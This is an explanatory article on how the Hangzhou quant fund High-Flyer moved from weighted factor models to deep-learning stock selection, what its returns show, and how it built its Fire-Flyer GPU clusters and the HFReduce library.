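# High-Flyer's move to deep-learning trading and its identity as an AI company

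## From weighted factors to neural networks, 2008 to 2018

High-Flyer (幻方) is a quantitative hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, best known abroad for creating the AI laboratory DeepSeek. It manages more than 70 billion yuan, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China's quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). *Billions Going to China's Quants Takes Flight to Global Funds* (Chen, Zhang and Yu, 2020) traces the firm to three Zhejiang University engineers who began trading as students during the global financial crisis. High-Flyer dates its first attempts at automated trading to 2008, and its two mainland fund managers came under the industry regulator in 2015 and 2016. One of the three engineers, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in early 2025, found from corporate records that Liang holds 55% of the shares and 99% of the votes. The firm emphasizes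 that none of its founding team had worked at an overseas hedge fund. Founders of rival Chinese funds often had, including Qiu Huiming of Minghong, who came home from Millennium Management in the United States.

In a speech on 30 August 2019, which the newsletter Geopolitechs has translated in full, Liang defined a quantitative fund as one in which a program, not a person, decides what to buy and sell. He said the portfolio manager at such a firm is "essentially a cluster of servers". Automatic order placement does not make a fund quantitative, in his view, because many traditional mutual funds use it and many quantitative firms still place orders by hand.

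High-Flyer's home market is A-shares, the shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in yuan in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Private individuals do much of the trading there. Lu Zhengzhe, High-Flyer's chief executive, argued in a June 2020 interview that their emotional trading leaves patterns in prices and volumes that a program can find (English text in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*). At first, few professionals competed to exploit those patterns. A Chinese fund manager said in Bloomberg's *China's Top Stock Fund Doubles Down on Quant-Fueled Strategy* (2017) that A-share investors had not known of quantitative trading until 2015.

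Such a fund sells excess return, or alpha, which is the part of its return above that of a benchmark index. If the index rises 10% in a year and the fund rises 25%, the excess return is 15 percentage points. High-Flyer offers it in two forms, and Lu said that both use the same stock-selection model. An index-enhanced fund stays fully invested in shares, so its clients get the market's gains and losses plus the excess return. A hedged fund puts part of its capital into derivatives that offset the market's movements, which leaves roughly the excess return alone.

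To select stocks, the program needs factors. A factor is a measurable feature of a stock, such as its recent price change or its trading volume, that helps to predict its return. The traditional multi-factor model gives each factor a weight and adds up the results:

score = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + … + wn × fn

Researchers fit the factor weights to past data, rank stocks by their weighted scores and buy those at the top. The first generation of Chinese quantitative funds took its factors from company accounts. Many of these factors stopped working after 2014 and 2015, Lu said, and the funds that grew fastest from 2016 to 2020 used price-volume signals, predictors built from past prices and trading volumes. Liang estimated in 2019 that private funds managed about 200 billion yuan using daily price-volume models, out of 250 to 500 billion yuan in Chinese quantitative investing overall.

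### What a network adds to a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, each factor pushes the score by the same amount whatever the other factors are doing. This is a real limitation, and a toy market is enough to show it. (The example is an illustration, not High-Flyer's model.)

Let x1 be +1 if a stock's price rose today and −1 if it fell. Let x2 be +1 if trading volume was high and −1 if it was low. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and tomorrow's return is always 0.5% × x1 × x2, so price moves on high volume continue the next day and price moves on low volume reverse.

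A linear model forecasts the next return as a + b1 × x1 + b2 × x2. After a day on which the price rose, the next return is +0.5% half the time and −0.5% the other half, so the average is zero. The same holds after a fall, after high volume and after low volume. The best-fitting values of a, b1 and b2 are therefore all zero, and the model forecasts a return of zero every day even though the market is perfectly predictable.

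A neural network puts a layer of "hidden units" between inputs and output. Each unit takes its own weighted sum and passes it through a simple bent function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two hidden units suffice here:

forecast = 0.5% × [ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − 1]

| Price (x1) | Volume (x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(−x1 − x2) | Network's forecast | Actual return | Linear forecast |
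|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5% × (2 + 0 − 1) = +0.5% | +0.5% | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% × (0 + 0 − 1) = −0.5% | −0.5% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% × (0 + 0 − 1) = −0.5% | −0.5% | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5% × (0 + 2 − 1) = +0.5% | +0.5% | 0 |

A researcher who suspected the pattern could fix the linear model by adding x1 × x2 as a third factor. But the researcher would have to suspect the right combination, and a hundred factors make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Real interactions also need not be simple products. Training a neural network searches for interactions without the researcher having to name them in advance. Decision trees, an older kind of machine learning, can also do this. Deep learning uses networks with several layers, so that later units can combine the outputs of earlier ones.

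A model flexible enough to find hidden patterns will also find patterns that are only noise, and stock returns are mostly noise. In tests from the period, the gain was modest. Lin (2017), in *人工智能选股之循环神经网络模型*, a report for the brokerage Huatai Securities, tried three recurrent networks (networks designed for sequential data) on monthly A-share selection from January 2011 to October 2017. On data held back from training, their average accuracy was between 56.9% and 58.6%. Their AUC, a measure of ranking ability where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.54 and 0.56. The networks beat linear regression on annual excess return, and on excess return relative to its variability, but mostly had larger maximum drawdowns (the largest fall from a previous peak). On this evidence, the theoretical advantage in the toy market carries over to real Chinese stocks, but is much weaker. Lin did not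 test High-Flyer's models, and it is easier to do well in a backtest than in live trading.

### The firm's dates, and other versions of them

High-Flyer's history page describes the firm's move to deep learning. At first its algorithms were mainly linear models and traditional machine learning, run mainly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. On 21 October 2016 it opened its first live stock position generated by a deep-learning model, using GPUs, chips that perform many simple operations at once, for the calculation. By the end of 2017 it had applied AI models to "almost all" of its strategies. Computing power then ran short because complex models had outgrown training on a single machine and demand for training kept rising while hardware was limited. The company decided to develop in the direction of AI, probably in 2018, since the decision falls between the 2017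 entry and the registration of its research company, High-Flyer AI, in 2019.

The page gives the exact date of the first trade and the type of chip used, but not the size of the position, the result or a description of the network.

Other accounts date the change differently. According to High-Flyer's fund page, deep learning was "fully implemented" for trading in 2017. Lu said in the June 2020 interview that the firm first did "live data testing" of machine learning and deep learning in 2015, built a comprehensive multi-factor framework by 2017, and had moved its products and asset management to an AI-driven development system by 2018. Chen and colleagues, whose article appeared ten days before that interview and quotes Lu repeatedly, wrote that the firm experimented with a multi-factor, price-volume model in 2016, began testing it in trading in 2017, and adopted machine learning more broadly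 after that.

Some of these accounts can be reconciled. If High-Flyer ran a model on live prices in 2015 without sending orders, a first real position in October 2016 is the natural next step. If Lu meant tests with real money, the two dates conflict. The English translation allows either reading. The end-of-2017 date probably refers to the models behind the trades, and the 2018 date to the reorganisation of products and teams around them. Finishing a multi-factor framework in 2017 is also consistent with moving to neural networks, because the networks take factors as input. Lu listed factor exploration and network training as parts of one process.

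The Bloomberg version is harder to reconcile with the rest, because if testing in trading began in 2017, there was no live position in October 2016. The article seems unlikely to be describing some other, non-neural model, since the sentence directly follows one about how machine learning had caught the attention of Xu Jin, another of the founders. The sentence also puts the wider adoption after the 2017 tests. For "almost all" strategies to have switched by that December, the firm would have had to go from first tests to nearly complete adoption within a year, which is fast but possible for a small firm whose strategies share one selection model. Perhaps the likeliest explanation, though only a guess, is that the October 2016 trade took place but was small enough for someone to describe the whole of 2016 as experiment four years later. Both versions probably come from the company, so neither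 is an independent check on the other.

"Fully implemented" is the weakest of the claims, at least if it means that neural networks made every decision. Liang said in August 2019 that High-Flyer's products already included models based on company fundamentals, though these may have been a late addition, and that these models so far used only traditional methods. Chen and colleagues also mention a "focused machine learning strategy" with less than 100 million yuan in it, at a time when the firm managed 20 billion. It would be strange to offer a separate fund of that kind, with under half a percent of the assets, if the rest already ran on machine learning alone. The history page's wording fits this evidence better, since a model can be "applied to" a strategy as one ingredient among several.

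All of these accounts are retrospective. The firm's earliest known public statement on the subject is Liang's speech of August 2019, nearly three years after the trade. The Wire China (2025) includes a photograph of Liang delivering it in Shanghai, so the date of the speech does not depend on the firm's account. However, the speech describes the industry and does not mention the trade. The history page is later still, because it covers charitable donations that Caproasia dates to 2022. The exact date of the trade may well come from trading records, but High-Flyer has not published such records alongside it.

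By its own account, High-Flyer had a live deep-learning position in October 2016. That would put it among the early users anywhere, but other funds were already using machine learning. Its Chinese rival Inno also began developing AI strategies in 2016, according to Zhang (2026) in *因诺资产徐书楠：量化将步入多策略时代 持续进化才能穿越周期*, a profile of Inno's founder. Abroad, the hedge fund Millburn had used machine learning since 2013. In September 2016, Risk.net's *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016) reported that the London manager Man AHL already had clients' money in machine learning and its own seed capital in deep learning. Deep learning was the rarer of the two, and Harris (2016) wrote that July, in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Trading*, that its use in finance did not yet seem commonplace. By November, speakers at a New York conference were crediting GPUs, cloud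 computing and new data sets for the rising interest in machine-learning strategies, according to Markets Media's *AI Pushes Quants in New Directions* (2016).

### Why factor models gave way

Liang also gave a reason for the change in his 2019 speech. Before 2017, he said, Chinese funds treated the multi-factor model as a cure-all. Many copied WorldQuant, an American firm that employed large teams to find as many factors as possible, and they competed to have the most effective ones. By 2017, really new factors had become very hard to find. From then on, AI gradually replaced the traditional multi-factor framework.

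The toy market helps explain this. When everyone has the price and volume factors, and each has a weight of zero, a linear model can't earn anything from them. A network still can, because it uses the two jointly. Funds that had run out of new inputs therefore had good reason to look for better ways to combine the old ones, many of which were available. Wu, Wei and Zhang note in *机器学习视角下中国股票资产收益率可预测性研究* that academics had by then proposed more than 400 stock characteristics as predictors, which they call the "factor zoo".

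Competition added urgency. Funds saw one another's results every week, Liang said, and clients telephoned as soon as a manager fell behind.

Liang was speaking at an awards event, and his firm had bet on AI, so it is useful to check his account against other sources. A 2022 China Securities Journal profile of the rival fund Ubiquant describes the same change but dates it about a year later. According to the profile, the industry relied on statistical methods before 2018 and found factors by hand or by having machines enumerate candidates. Ubiquant began switching to AI after 2018 and built its AI team between 2019 and early 2020. *Quant 4.0*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, divides the history of the field along similar lines, with large "alpha factories" giving way to deep learning that looks for nonlinear pricing rules. The order of events therefore looks right, but the year 2017 is less certain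 and may reflect when High-Flyer itself moved.

Liang made a bolder claim in the speech, that the ability of quantitative funds doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. He conceded that average returns had hardly changed over the previous few years, which he attributed to the market becoming more efficient at the same pace. That may be right, but returns would also be flat if the funds had barely improved, so flat returns are not evidence for the doubling.

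Liang also described a stage beyond AI, saying that by 2019 frameworks that combined several strategies were already starting to overtake it. Liang gave the example of a fund of 4 billion yuan with four models. Ordinary diversification gives each model 1 billion, and the fund earns the average of the four. Under what Liang called multi-strategy integration, all four models trade the same 4 billion at once as a single large strategy. For instance, if the daily model holds a stock for a week, the intraday model can buy and sell around that holding as the price moves. Each model needs its own team, so costs rise faster than revenue, and Liang expected firms that could not organise several teams to struggle. Liang said High-Flyer itself still needed at least another one to two years to finish the work.

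## What the firm says its models do, and what its returns show

By the middle of 2020, High-Flyer was defining itself by its use of AI. Lu said in the interview that Pekingnology translated that training deep neural networks was the core of the firm's approach, and that for this reason "we define ourselves as a hedge fund that fully relies on artificial intelligence". High-Flyer's English website has a shorter description, "Specialized in AI". Lu was claiming that the firm's decisions come from neural networks. Liang's remark in 2019 that a portfolio manager is in effect a cluster of servers was a much weaker claim, because he was describing quantitative funds in general, and their servers could just as well be adding up weighted factors.

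### From data to orders

The process Lu described begins with three kinds of data. Market data are mainly prices and trading volumes. Macroeconomic and fundamental data cover the economy and company accounts. Alternative data come from other sources (online sales are a typical example), and the firm structures these data before the networks use them. According to its website, High-Flyer has collected more than 10 petabytes of data since 2008 and also builds language-processing models to analyse financial and economic behaviour.

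The networks use these inputs to predict how much each stock's price will change over a set period. A program then turns the predictions into a portfolio. The stocks with the highest forecasts might all be in one industry, so the program can't simply buy those. Lu listed portfolio optimisation and risk management as separate jobs. Trading algorithms then place the orders. Lu said the firm had automated every step, including data collection.

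The same stock-selection model serves both index-enhanced and hedged funds. Suppose the chosen stocks beat the index by 15 percentage points in a year when the index falls 10%. An index-enhanced fund, which holds only these stocks, gains 5%. A hedged fund has to keep some cash as security for its index futures, so it can't put all its capital into stocks. Yuan Yu, founder of the rival fund Mingshi, puts the usable share in China at 80%, according to *百亿私募的“量化时刻”* (Yang, 2026). The stocks then add 4% to the hedged fund, and the futures, which gain when the index falls, add 8%, for a total of 12% before costs. If the index had instead risen 10% and the stocks had beaten it by the same margin, the stocks would have added 20% and the futures would have lost 8%, again leaving a 12% gain. But if the chosen stocks lag the index, the hedged fund loses money even in a rising market.

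The model can profitably invest only a limited amount of money, because a fund's own buying pushes up a stock's price and leaves less of the predicted gain. Lu said a fund's trading can't exceed a certain share of the market's volume, and that the limit tightens as the fund trades more often. In June 2020 he put High-Flyer's capacity at over 50 billion yuan, given market turnover of 500 to 600 billion yuan a day.

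Leading quantitative funds turn over their assets between ten and twenty times a year, according to *从梁文锋到王琛* (Xu, 2026). By a rough calculation, a fund of 50 billion yuan with a turnover of 15 times a year would buy about 3 billion yuan of shares a day and sell as much, which is roughly 1% of the market's turnover. The orders matter more than that percentage suggests because they are concentrated in particular stocks, and rivals with similar signals place theirs at the same time.

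High-Flyer has not published its networks' architecture, how far ahead they predict, their accuracy, or any comparison with the models they replaced. Even their approximate size is unclear. Lu said in 2020 that the models had become too complex for general-purpose computers, but Liang told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that purely quantitative investing would need "just a few cards", meaning GPUs. Liang may have been exaggerating, but his remark hints that the trading models are tiny compared with language models.

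The word "fully" also needs qualifying. According to Liang, the firm's fundamental models still used traditional methods in 2019. In June 2020 Lu said that High-Flyer was still refining its forecasts of companies' financial results and aimed to combine them with its trading strategies in the future. So the networks may well have run the price-volume strategies, which Lu called the largest source of the firm's excess return, without running everything.

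### Growth and the 2021 apology

Liang said in his 2019 speech that clients considered it poor to beat the index by less than 25 percentage points in a year. (The Geopolitechs translation has "underperform", apparently a mistake.) High-Flyer managed more than 20 billion yuan by June 2020. By September 2021 it managed about 90 billion, which made it the largest quantitative hedge fund in China, according to Bloomberg. Shen and Li (2022), in *China's quant funds become victims of their own success*, put the figure at roughly 100 billion around the new year, although a company representative had said in December that assets had dropped notably since September.

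The drop followed the firm's worst loss to that point. One High-Flyer fund tracks the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized and smaller companies. Shen and Li reported that in the last quarter of 2021 it lost 13.1% while the index gained 3.6%, and that one of the firm's hedged funds lost 12.1%. These figures fit Lu's account of a shared model quite well. The index-enhanced fund trailed its index by 16.7 points, and 80% of that is 13.4, close to what the hedged fund lost. High-Flyer's funds lost more than 11% on average. That was the worst result among the 28 largest Chinese quantitative managers, seven of which made money that quarter, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Hedgeweek.

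High-Flyer apologised for its losses in a letter on WeChat on 28 December 2021, writing "We feel deeply guilty" but giving no figure. finews.asia's *China's Biggest Quant Hedge Fund Apologizes* paraphrases the firm's explanation that its AI had chosen stocks in line with their long-term value but had timed the trades badly. The models also tended to take on more risk in search of higher returns when markets moved sharply, which deepened the losses. High-Flyer put part of the blame on the industry's rapid growth, which had left many funds with similar trades. It was adjusting its models, controlling its size and making its positions less concentrated.

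The distinction between selection and timing is a bit convenient. Lu had said that quantitative investing trades on shorter-term price movements and leaves long-term value to others, and for a model that trades this way, a forecast that comes true too late is wrong.

The admission about risk is more informative, though the firm did not explain how it happened. Violent price moves may have led to more extreme forecasts, and the portfolio program, which sizes positions by forecast, may then have taken bigger positions just when the forecasts were least reliable. Shi Ke, a partner at the hedge fund manager iFund, told Shen and Li that AI can analyse historical data well but may not react quickly when the market suddenly changes direction.

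Shi also thought the top funds were too big. Turnover in A-shares exceeded a trillion yuan on most days of 2021, about twice the figure Lu had used, so by Lu's yardstick High-Flyer's capacity should have doubled too, to 100 billion yuan or more. The firm was near that limit but not clearly past it. However, the yardstick applies to one fund at a time, and funds with similar signals compete for the same trading volume. Citic Securities estimated that the sector had grown tenfold in four years, to 1 trillion yuan. Crowding therefore seems a better explanation than High-Flyer's size alone, though it doesn't explain why the firm did worse than 27 other large managers that faced the same crowding.

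### Results since 2022

Starting in September 2021, some products of High-Flyer and other large managers fell more than 20% from their peaks, China Securities Journal reported in February 2023. In July 2022 High-Flyer started four funds that each track a single industry. This was unusual because a smaller pool gives a model fewer stocks to choose from. By 3 February 2023 the new-energy fund had lost 17.43%. The other three had returned between −2.34% and 1.21%, and two of the four trailed their industry indices.

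In early 2024 many quantitative funds rushed to sell small-company shares at the same time. High-Flyer's funds lost an average of 9.5% in the first part of that year, according to a March 2024 Wall Street Journal article that Pekingnology quotes. The firm's return since 2016 was 13% a year, according to the same article, but this figure is hard to interpret without the index return for the same years.

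In a letter that Fortune (2024) describes, High-Flyer told investors it had fallen behind the indices that February because its products often held more than 2,000 stocks each. In the week to 8 February, the CSI 500 rose almost 13%, but only 11% of mainland stocks rose more. A fund that holds so many stocks will usually trail an index in such a week, whatever kind of model picks them.

The next year, 2025, was the firm's best on public record. High-Flyer's funds gained 56.6% on average, Hedgeweek reported, second only to Lingjun's gain of more than 70% among Chinese quantitative managers with over 10 billion yuan. The firm had stopped running hedged funds in 2024, so its clients received the full gain of a strong market. China Securities Journal put the average return of index-enhanced funds in 2025 at about 45%, of which 16.75 points were excess return, which leaves about 28 points from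 the market. If High-Flyer's funds had a similar mix of benchmarks, about half of their gain came from the market and half from beating it, which would still put their excess return well above the average fund's.

Most of that gain has since gone. In July 2026 technology shares fell steeply, and all nine High-Flyer products with public figures lost more than 20% in the month, according to Li's *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (2026). That left eight of them down for the year and the ninth up 0.04%. Unhedged quantitative funds lost 17% on average that month, according to CFi's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026). Some of High-Flyer's largest rivals did better. At the end of July, 14 of Jiukun's 15 listed products and 13 of Yanfu's 14 were still up for the year, though products that track different indices are not strictly comparable.

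October was nearly as bad, with an index of unhedged Chinese quantitative funds falling 13.93%, according to Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026). Some High-Flyer products lost more than 15% in a month, according to China Economic Net's *每日经济新闻：幻方量化部分产品大幅回撤 单月跌超15%* (2026). By 29 November the firm's products were generally down more than 20% for the year, according to JRJ's market column *李蓓业绩差？私募产品大回撤* (2026). A client who earned the average 56.6% in 2025 and then lost 20% would be about 25% ahead over the two years.

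Estimates of the firm's size in 2026 vary widely. Hedgeweek put it at more than 70 billion yuan in January, while Xu reported in July that it might have reached 140 billion or more. Analysts inferred the larger figure from the shareholdings behind applications for new share issues. That figure may include the firm's own capital as well as clients' money, and people in the industry have long believed that a large part of the money is High-Flyer's own.

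### How much of this is deep learning?

Nobody can answer that question from these returns, because part of each year's result comes from the market and rivals use similar methods. Yuan said in June 2026 that AI had become standard equipment throughout Chinese quantitative investing. If nearly every large fund uses neural networks, a fund's rank among them depends on the quality of its networks and on its data, risk limits, size and choice of index, and the rank doesn't separate these effects.

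How far a fund beats its index can depend heavily on which index it tracks. In the first half of 2026, funds that track the CSI 300, an index of the largest companies, beat it by 7.28 points on average, while CSI 500 funds beat theirs by only 0.85, according to China Securities Journal. Fund managers told the newspaper that a few popular technology stocks had driven the CSI 500's rise, so funds with widely spread holdings missed much of it. High-Flyer had described the same problem to its investors in 2024.

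An ablation would be a much better test. High-Flyer would run its system twice over the same period, once with the networks and once with a linear model in their place, and keep the data, portfolio rules and trading costs the same. The firm has presumably made such comparisons, but none is public. Lu conceded in 2020 that the benefits of the firm's extra computing power did not show up immediately in the value of its funds.

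Academic work comes closer to such a test, using public data. Wu, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Are Stock Returns Predictable in China?*, used several kinds of model to predict each A-share's return in the following month from 108 characteristics. They tested the models on data from 2010 to 2019. Out-of-sample R² is the share of the variation in returns that a model's forecasts account for, on data it was not trained on. A model that scores zero does no better than forecasting a return of zero every time. The last two columns describe an equally weighted portfolio of the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts. The Sharpe ratio is return relative to variability.

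| Model | R², all stocks | R², largest 300 | R², smallest 300 | Top tenth, monthly return | Top tenth, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares (linear) | 0.43% | 0.19% | 0.67% | 1.36% | 0.65 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.31% | 0.54% | 0.02% | 1.42% | 0.64 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0.16% | 1.01% | 0.45 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 0.27% | 0.02% | 0.36% | 1.63% | 0.70 |
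| Neural network, 2 layers | 0.76% | 0.15% | 0.98% | 1.56% | 0.62 |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.95% | 0.42 |

The two-layer network predicted best overall. Ordinary regression scored −0.35%, but it was a weak comparison because Wu and colleagues gave it only three of the characteristics. The network's lead over linear methods that used all of them was much smaller, and its top tenth of stocks had a slightly lower Sharpe ratio than theirs. Networks with three and four layers scored 0.21% and 0.67%, and this variation looks more like noise than evidence about how deep a network should be. Choosing the best of five networks after the test makes the method look better than it is. The two-layer network also did best on the smallest companies, where a fund of tens of billions of yuan has the least room to trade.

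In a 2019 summary of the research, Wu and colleagues wrote that one yuan invested at the start of 2010 would have become 1.18 yuan in the CSI 300 by August 2019, 3.30 with a "traditional" strategy and 26.27 with advanced AI. However, the Chinese text on the same page describes the "traditional" strategy as a basic AI algorithm, so both strategies may have used AI.

The 26.27 figure also very probably depends on short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope that their price will fall. Growth on that scale takes about 2.9% a month. In the 2020 paper, the two-layer network earned 3.03% a month by buying the top tenth of stocks and selling the bottom tenth short, and nearly half of this return came from the short sales. Buying alone turned 1 yuan into about 3.9 over the decade. That is the relevant figure for High-Flyer's present funds, which only buy, but even it is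 optimistic. The backtest trades at past prices, which its own orders can't affect. Wu and colleagues also took some of their characteristics from research that appeared during the test period, so an investor in 2010 would not have had the full list.

On this evidence, neural networks probably do better in A-shares than good linear methods using the same monthly data, but not by much. High-Flyer uses more frequent data and far more of it, which may contain more patterns for its networks to find, but nobody outside the firm can check this.

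### Was the AI label publicity?

In the 2023 interview, Yu told Liang that some people would think a quantitative fund was talking up AI to attract attention to its real business. Liang replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public.

This is a good answer for 2023. High-Flyer had stopped taking new money in November 2021, and Xu reports that in early 2025 its staff still had no plans to reopen the funds. The four industry funds of July 2022 suggest that the closure had exceptions or that the firm was using its own capital. Either way, a firm that turns clients away has little to gain from advertising to them, although a reputation for AI could still help it recruit engineers and keep its existing clients.

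But High-Flyer adopted the label earlier. Lu called it a fund that fully relies on AI in June 2020, when it was open to investors and about to grow from some 20 billion yuan to 90 billion in 15 months. Liang's reply doesn't cover that period, when the label could have been worth a lot in fees. That incentive doesn't make the label false, and the 2021 letter is some evidence that it was true. A firm that only claimed to use AI would have found it awkward to blame AI for a record loss, although an algorithm is also easier to blame than a colleague. Most likely High-Flyer did trade on neural networks and also found them useful for selling funds, at least while it was still selling them.

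## The High-Flyer AI research unit and its shared computers

When High-Flyer's trading models outgrew single machines, the firm had to train each one across many machines, which requires networks and software that a fund does not normally own. In 2019 High-Flyer registered a separate company, Hangzhou High-Flyer AI Fundamental Research Co., Ltd., whose engineers took on this work. High-Flyer describes the company's purpose as research on AI algorithms and their basic applications, and does not mention trading.

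In the interview that Pekingnology translated, Lu spoke of an "AI Lab", probably an informal name for High-Flyer AI. He credited the lab with the firm's computing power, and according to the firm's history page, High-Flyer AI's team built the first cluster. High-Flyer AI also publishes its code under the account name HFAiLab. Lu said almost no other quantitative investor in China had tried such a thing at the time. By June 2020 the firm had 120 people, more than half of them in AI, IT or research.

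### From one card to ten thousand

Liang told Yu that the firm's stock of GPUs grew gradually, from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. The 2015 figure is consistent with Lu's statement that the firm was testing deep learning that year. High-Flyer kept its machines in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred cards. The data centre could not meet the firm's needs beyond that, so High-Flyer built its own server room.

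The first cluster, Fire-Flyer I, began with 500 GPUs in 2019 and had 1,100 by the following year, so Liang's figure for 2019 is a little high. High-Flyer puts the total investment at about 200 million yuan. In June 2020 Lu said the firm had spent nearly 200 million yuan on hardware and software over three years, including more than 100 million on hardware. Both figures probably refer to the same spending, in which case software may have accounted for almost half.

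Lu also said that about 70% of annual revenue went into research and development. High-Flyer has not published its revenue, but the claim is plausible. Charging clients 1% a year on 20 billion yuan would have brought in 200 million before any performance fees, and 70% of that is 140 million, about twice the yearly cost of the computing.

High-Flyer retired Fire-Flyer I after 18 months and spent 1 billion yuan on its successor, Fire-Flyer II, which has about 10,000 A100s. The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU when construction began in 2021. Yu cites a Chinese press count that found no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023. Liang said High-Flyer got its A100s early because it had tested and planned for the new card in advance, while some cloud companies waited until customers wanted to rent machines for training.

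The 10,000 cards were probably not all running in 2021. According to the history page, an expansion in 2022 doubled the capacity of the cluster's first phase. The finished cluster has two network zones, each with about 600 eight-GPU machines, so the first phase was probably a single zone of around 5,000 GPUs.

### A cluster for small models

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the design. Liang is a co-author, and the group was describing its own choices three years later, after the cluster had gained a new use in training language models.

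The designers expected to train models with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Most well-known models of the time were that small, including ResNet for recognising images and BERT for processing text. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, or about 16 gigabytes for a billion parameters, plus working space. The A100s they bought have 40 gigabytes each, so each GPU can hold a complete copy of such a model. A much larger model has to be split across GPUs, which must then exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation.

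Nvidia sold the A100 in its own DGX-A100 server, which connects eight GPUs through NVLink, a very fast private connection, and has nine network cards. It also sold the A100 as a card for PCIe, the standard slot in ordinary servers. High-Flyer AI bought the PCIe version and put eight GPUs and one network card in each machine, a setup its engineers judged sufficient for their training jobs. They left room for NVLink bridges between pairs of GPUs and added these later for language models.

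An and colleagues compared the result with a DGX-A100 cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The costs are in relative units.

| | Fire-Flyer II | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication per GPU, FP16 format (trillion operations a second) | 220 | 263 |
| Matrix multiplication per GPU, TF32 format (trillion operations a second) | 107 | 131 |
| Price per machine | 60% | 100% |
| Power per machine | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
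| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Cost of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Cost of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total cost | 11,600 | 23,000 |

High-Flyer AI thus got about 83% of the speed at half the total cost. Nearly a third of the saving came from the network. A DGX cluster of this size needs about 10,000 connection points, while Fire-Flyer II needs one for each of its 1,250 GPU machines and two for each storage server. The engineers also saved money by building two networks joined by a few links, because a single network would have needed another layer of switches. The scheduling software allows only one job at a time to run across both networks.

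The 83% measures arithmetic inside each GPU. It leaves out communication between GPUs, where the DGX is furthest ahead, so the comparison overstates Fire-Flyer II's relative performance for any model that has to be split across GPUs. Communication matters less for the small models Fire-Flyer II was built to train, but the engineers still had to write their own software to make up for the cheap connections.

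### Adding gradients on the CPU

When many GPUs train one small model, each has its own copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. For each batch, a GPU computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to reduce the error. All the copies have to change in the same way, so every GPU needs the sum of all the gradients. A step called allreduce computes this sum and returns it to every GPU. Nvidia's standard library for this, NCCL, can do it by passing data around a ring of GPUs.

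High-Flyer AI's library, HFReduce, moves the addition to the CPU:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients, in chunks, to the machine's main memory.
2. Once a chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the CPU adds the eight versions together.
3. The machines combine their sums in a "double binary tree". In a binary tree, each machine adds the sums from up to two machines below it to its own and sends the result upward. The machine at the top then has the grand total, which travels back down. A machine at the bottom has less to do than one in the middle, so the library uses two trees with different machines at the bottom and sends half of the data through each.
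4. The CPU copies the total back to every GPU.

HFReduce reduces traffic over the PCIe connections. With n GPUs in a ring, each unit of data takes 2n − 1 transfers, shared among the n GPUs, so each connection carries (2n − 1)/n units in each direction. For two machines with 16 GPUs in total, that is 31/16, or about 1.94 units. With HFReduce, each GPU sends its gradients once and receives the total once, so each connection carries 1 unit in each direction, however many GPUs take part.

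An and colleagues timed both libraries on Fire-Flyer II with 186 mebibytes of data and 16 to 1,440 GPUs. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. Part of the gap comes from the cluster's CPUs, which limit direct transfers between a GPU and the network card to about 9 gibibytes (9.7 gigabytes) per second. Dividing that limit by 1.94 gives 5.0 gigabytes per second, close to NCCL's best result. The test shows that HFReduce suits these machines, but not that it is faster than NCCL in general, since NCCL could use NVLink on a DGX.

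Memory bandwidth limits HFReduce's speed. For each byte of gradient on a GPU, the machine reads or writes 24 bytes in main memory. The memory can move about 320 gigabytes per second, so the theoretical maximum is 13.3 gigabytes per second. An and colleagues thought 12 was realistic after allowing for the network, but they measured only a little over 8. They traced the shortfall to two of the eight GPUs, which share one port into the CPU. Each could send more than 27 gigabytes per second alone, but the port carries only about 37.5 for both. The CPU can't add up the chunks until it has one from every GPU, so the slow pair delays the other six.

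The library also saves time by leaving the GPU's processors free. Training computes gradients from the last layer of a network back to the first, and a separate copying unit on the GPU can send finished gradients while the processors work on the rest. In a test with VGG16, an image-recognition network, training with HFReduce took half as long as with NCCL.

HFReduce is older than the measurements An and colleagues published in 2024. High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a guide for users of the cluster, already describes adding gradients on the CPU. 小杞's *haiscale* (December 2022) presented a larger library, built on HFReduce, that could also divide a model among GPUs. It was tested on GPT-2 Medium, an early language model from OpenAI.

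### Storage and time-sharing

Thousands of GPUs also need a steady supply of data. Training usually reads examples in random order, so the common technique of fetching the next part of a file in advance doesn't help. High-Flyer AI wrote its own file system, 3FS, for this. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems* reports that DeepSeek has used 3FS since at least 2019, but DeepSeek did not exist until 2023, so the early user must have been High-Flyer AI.

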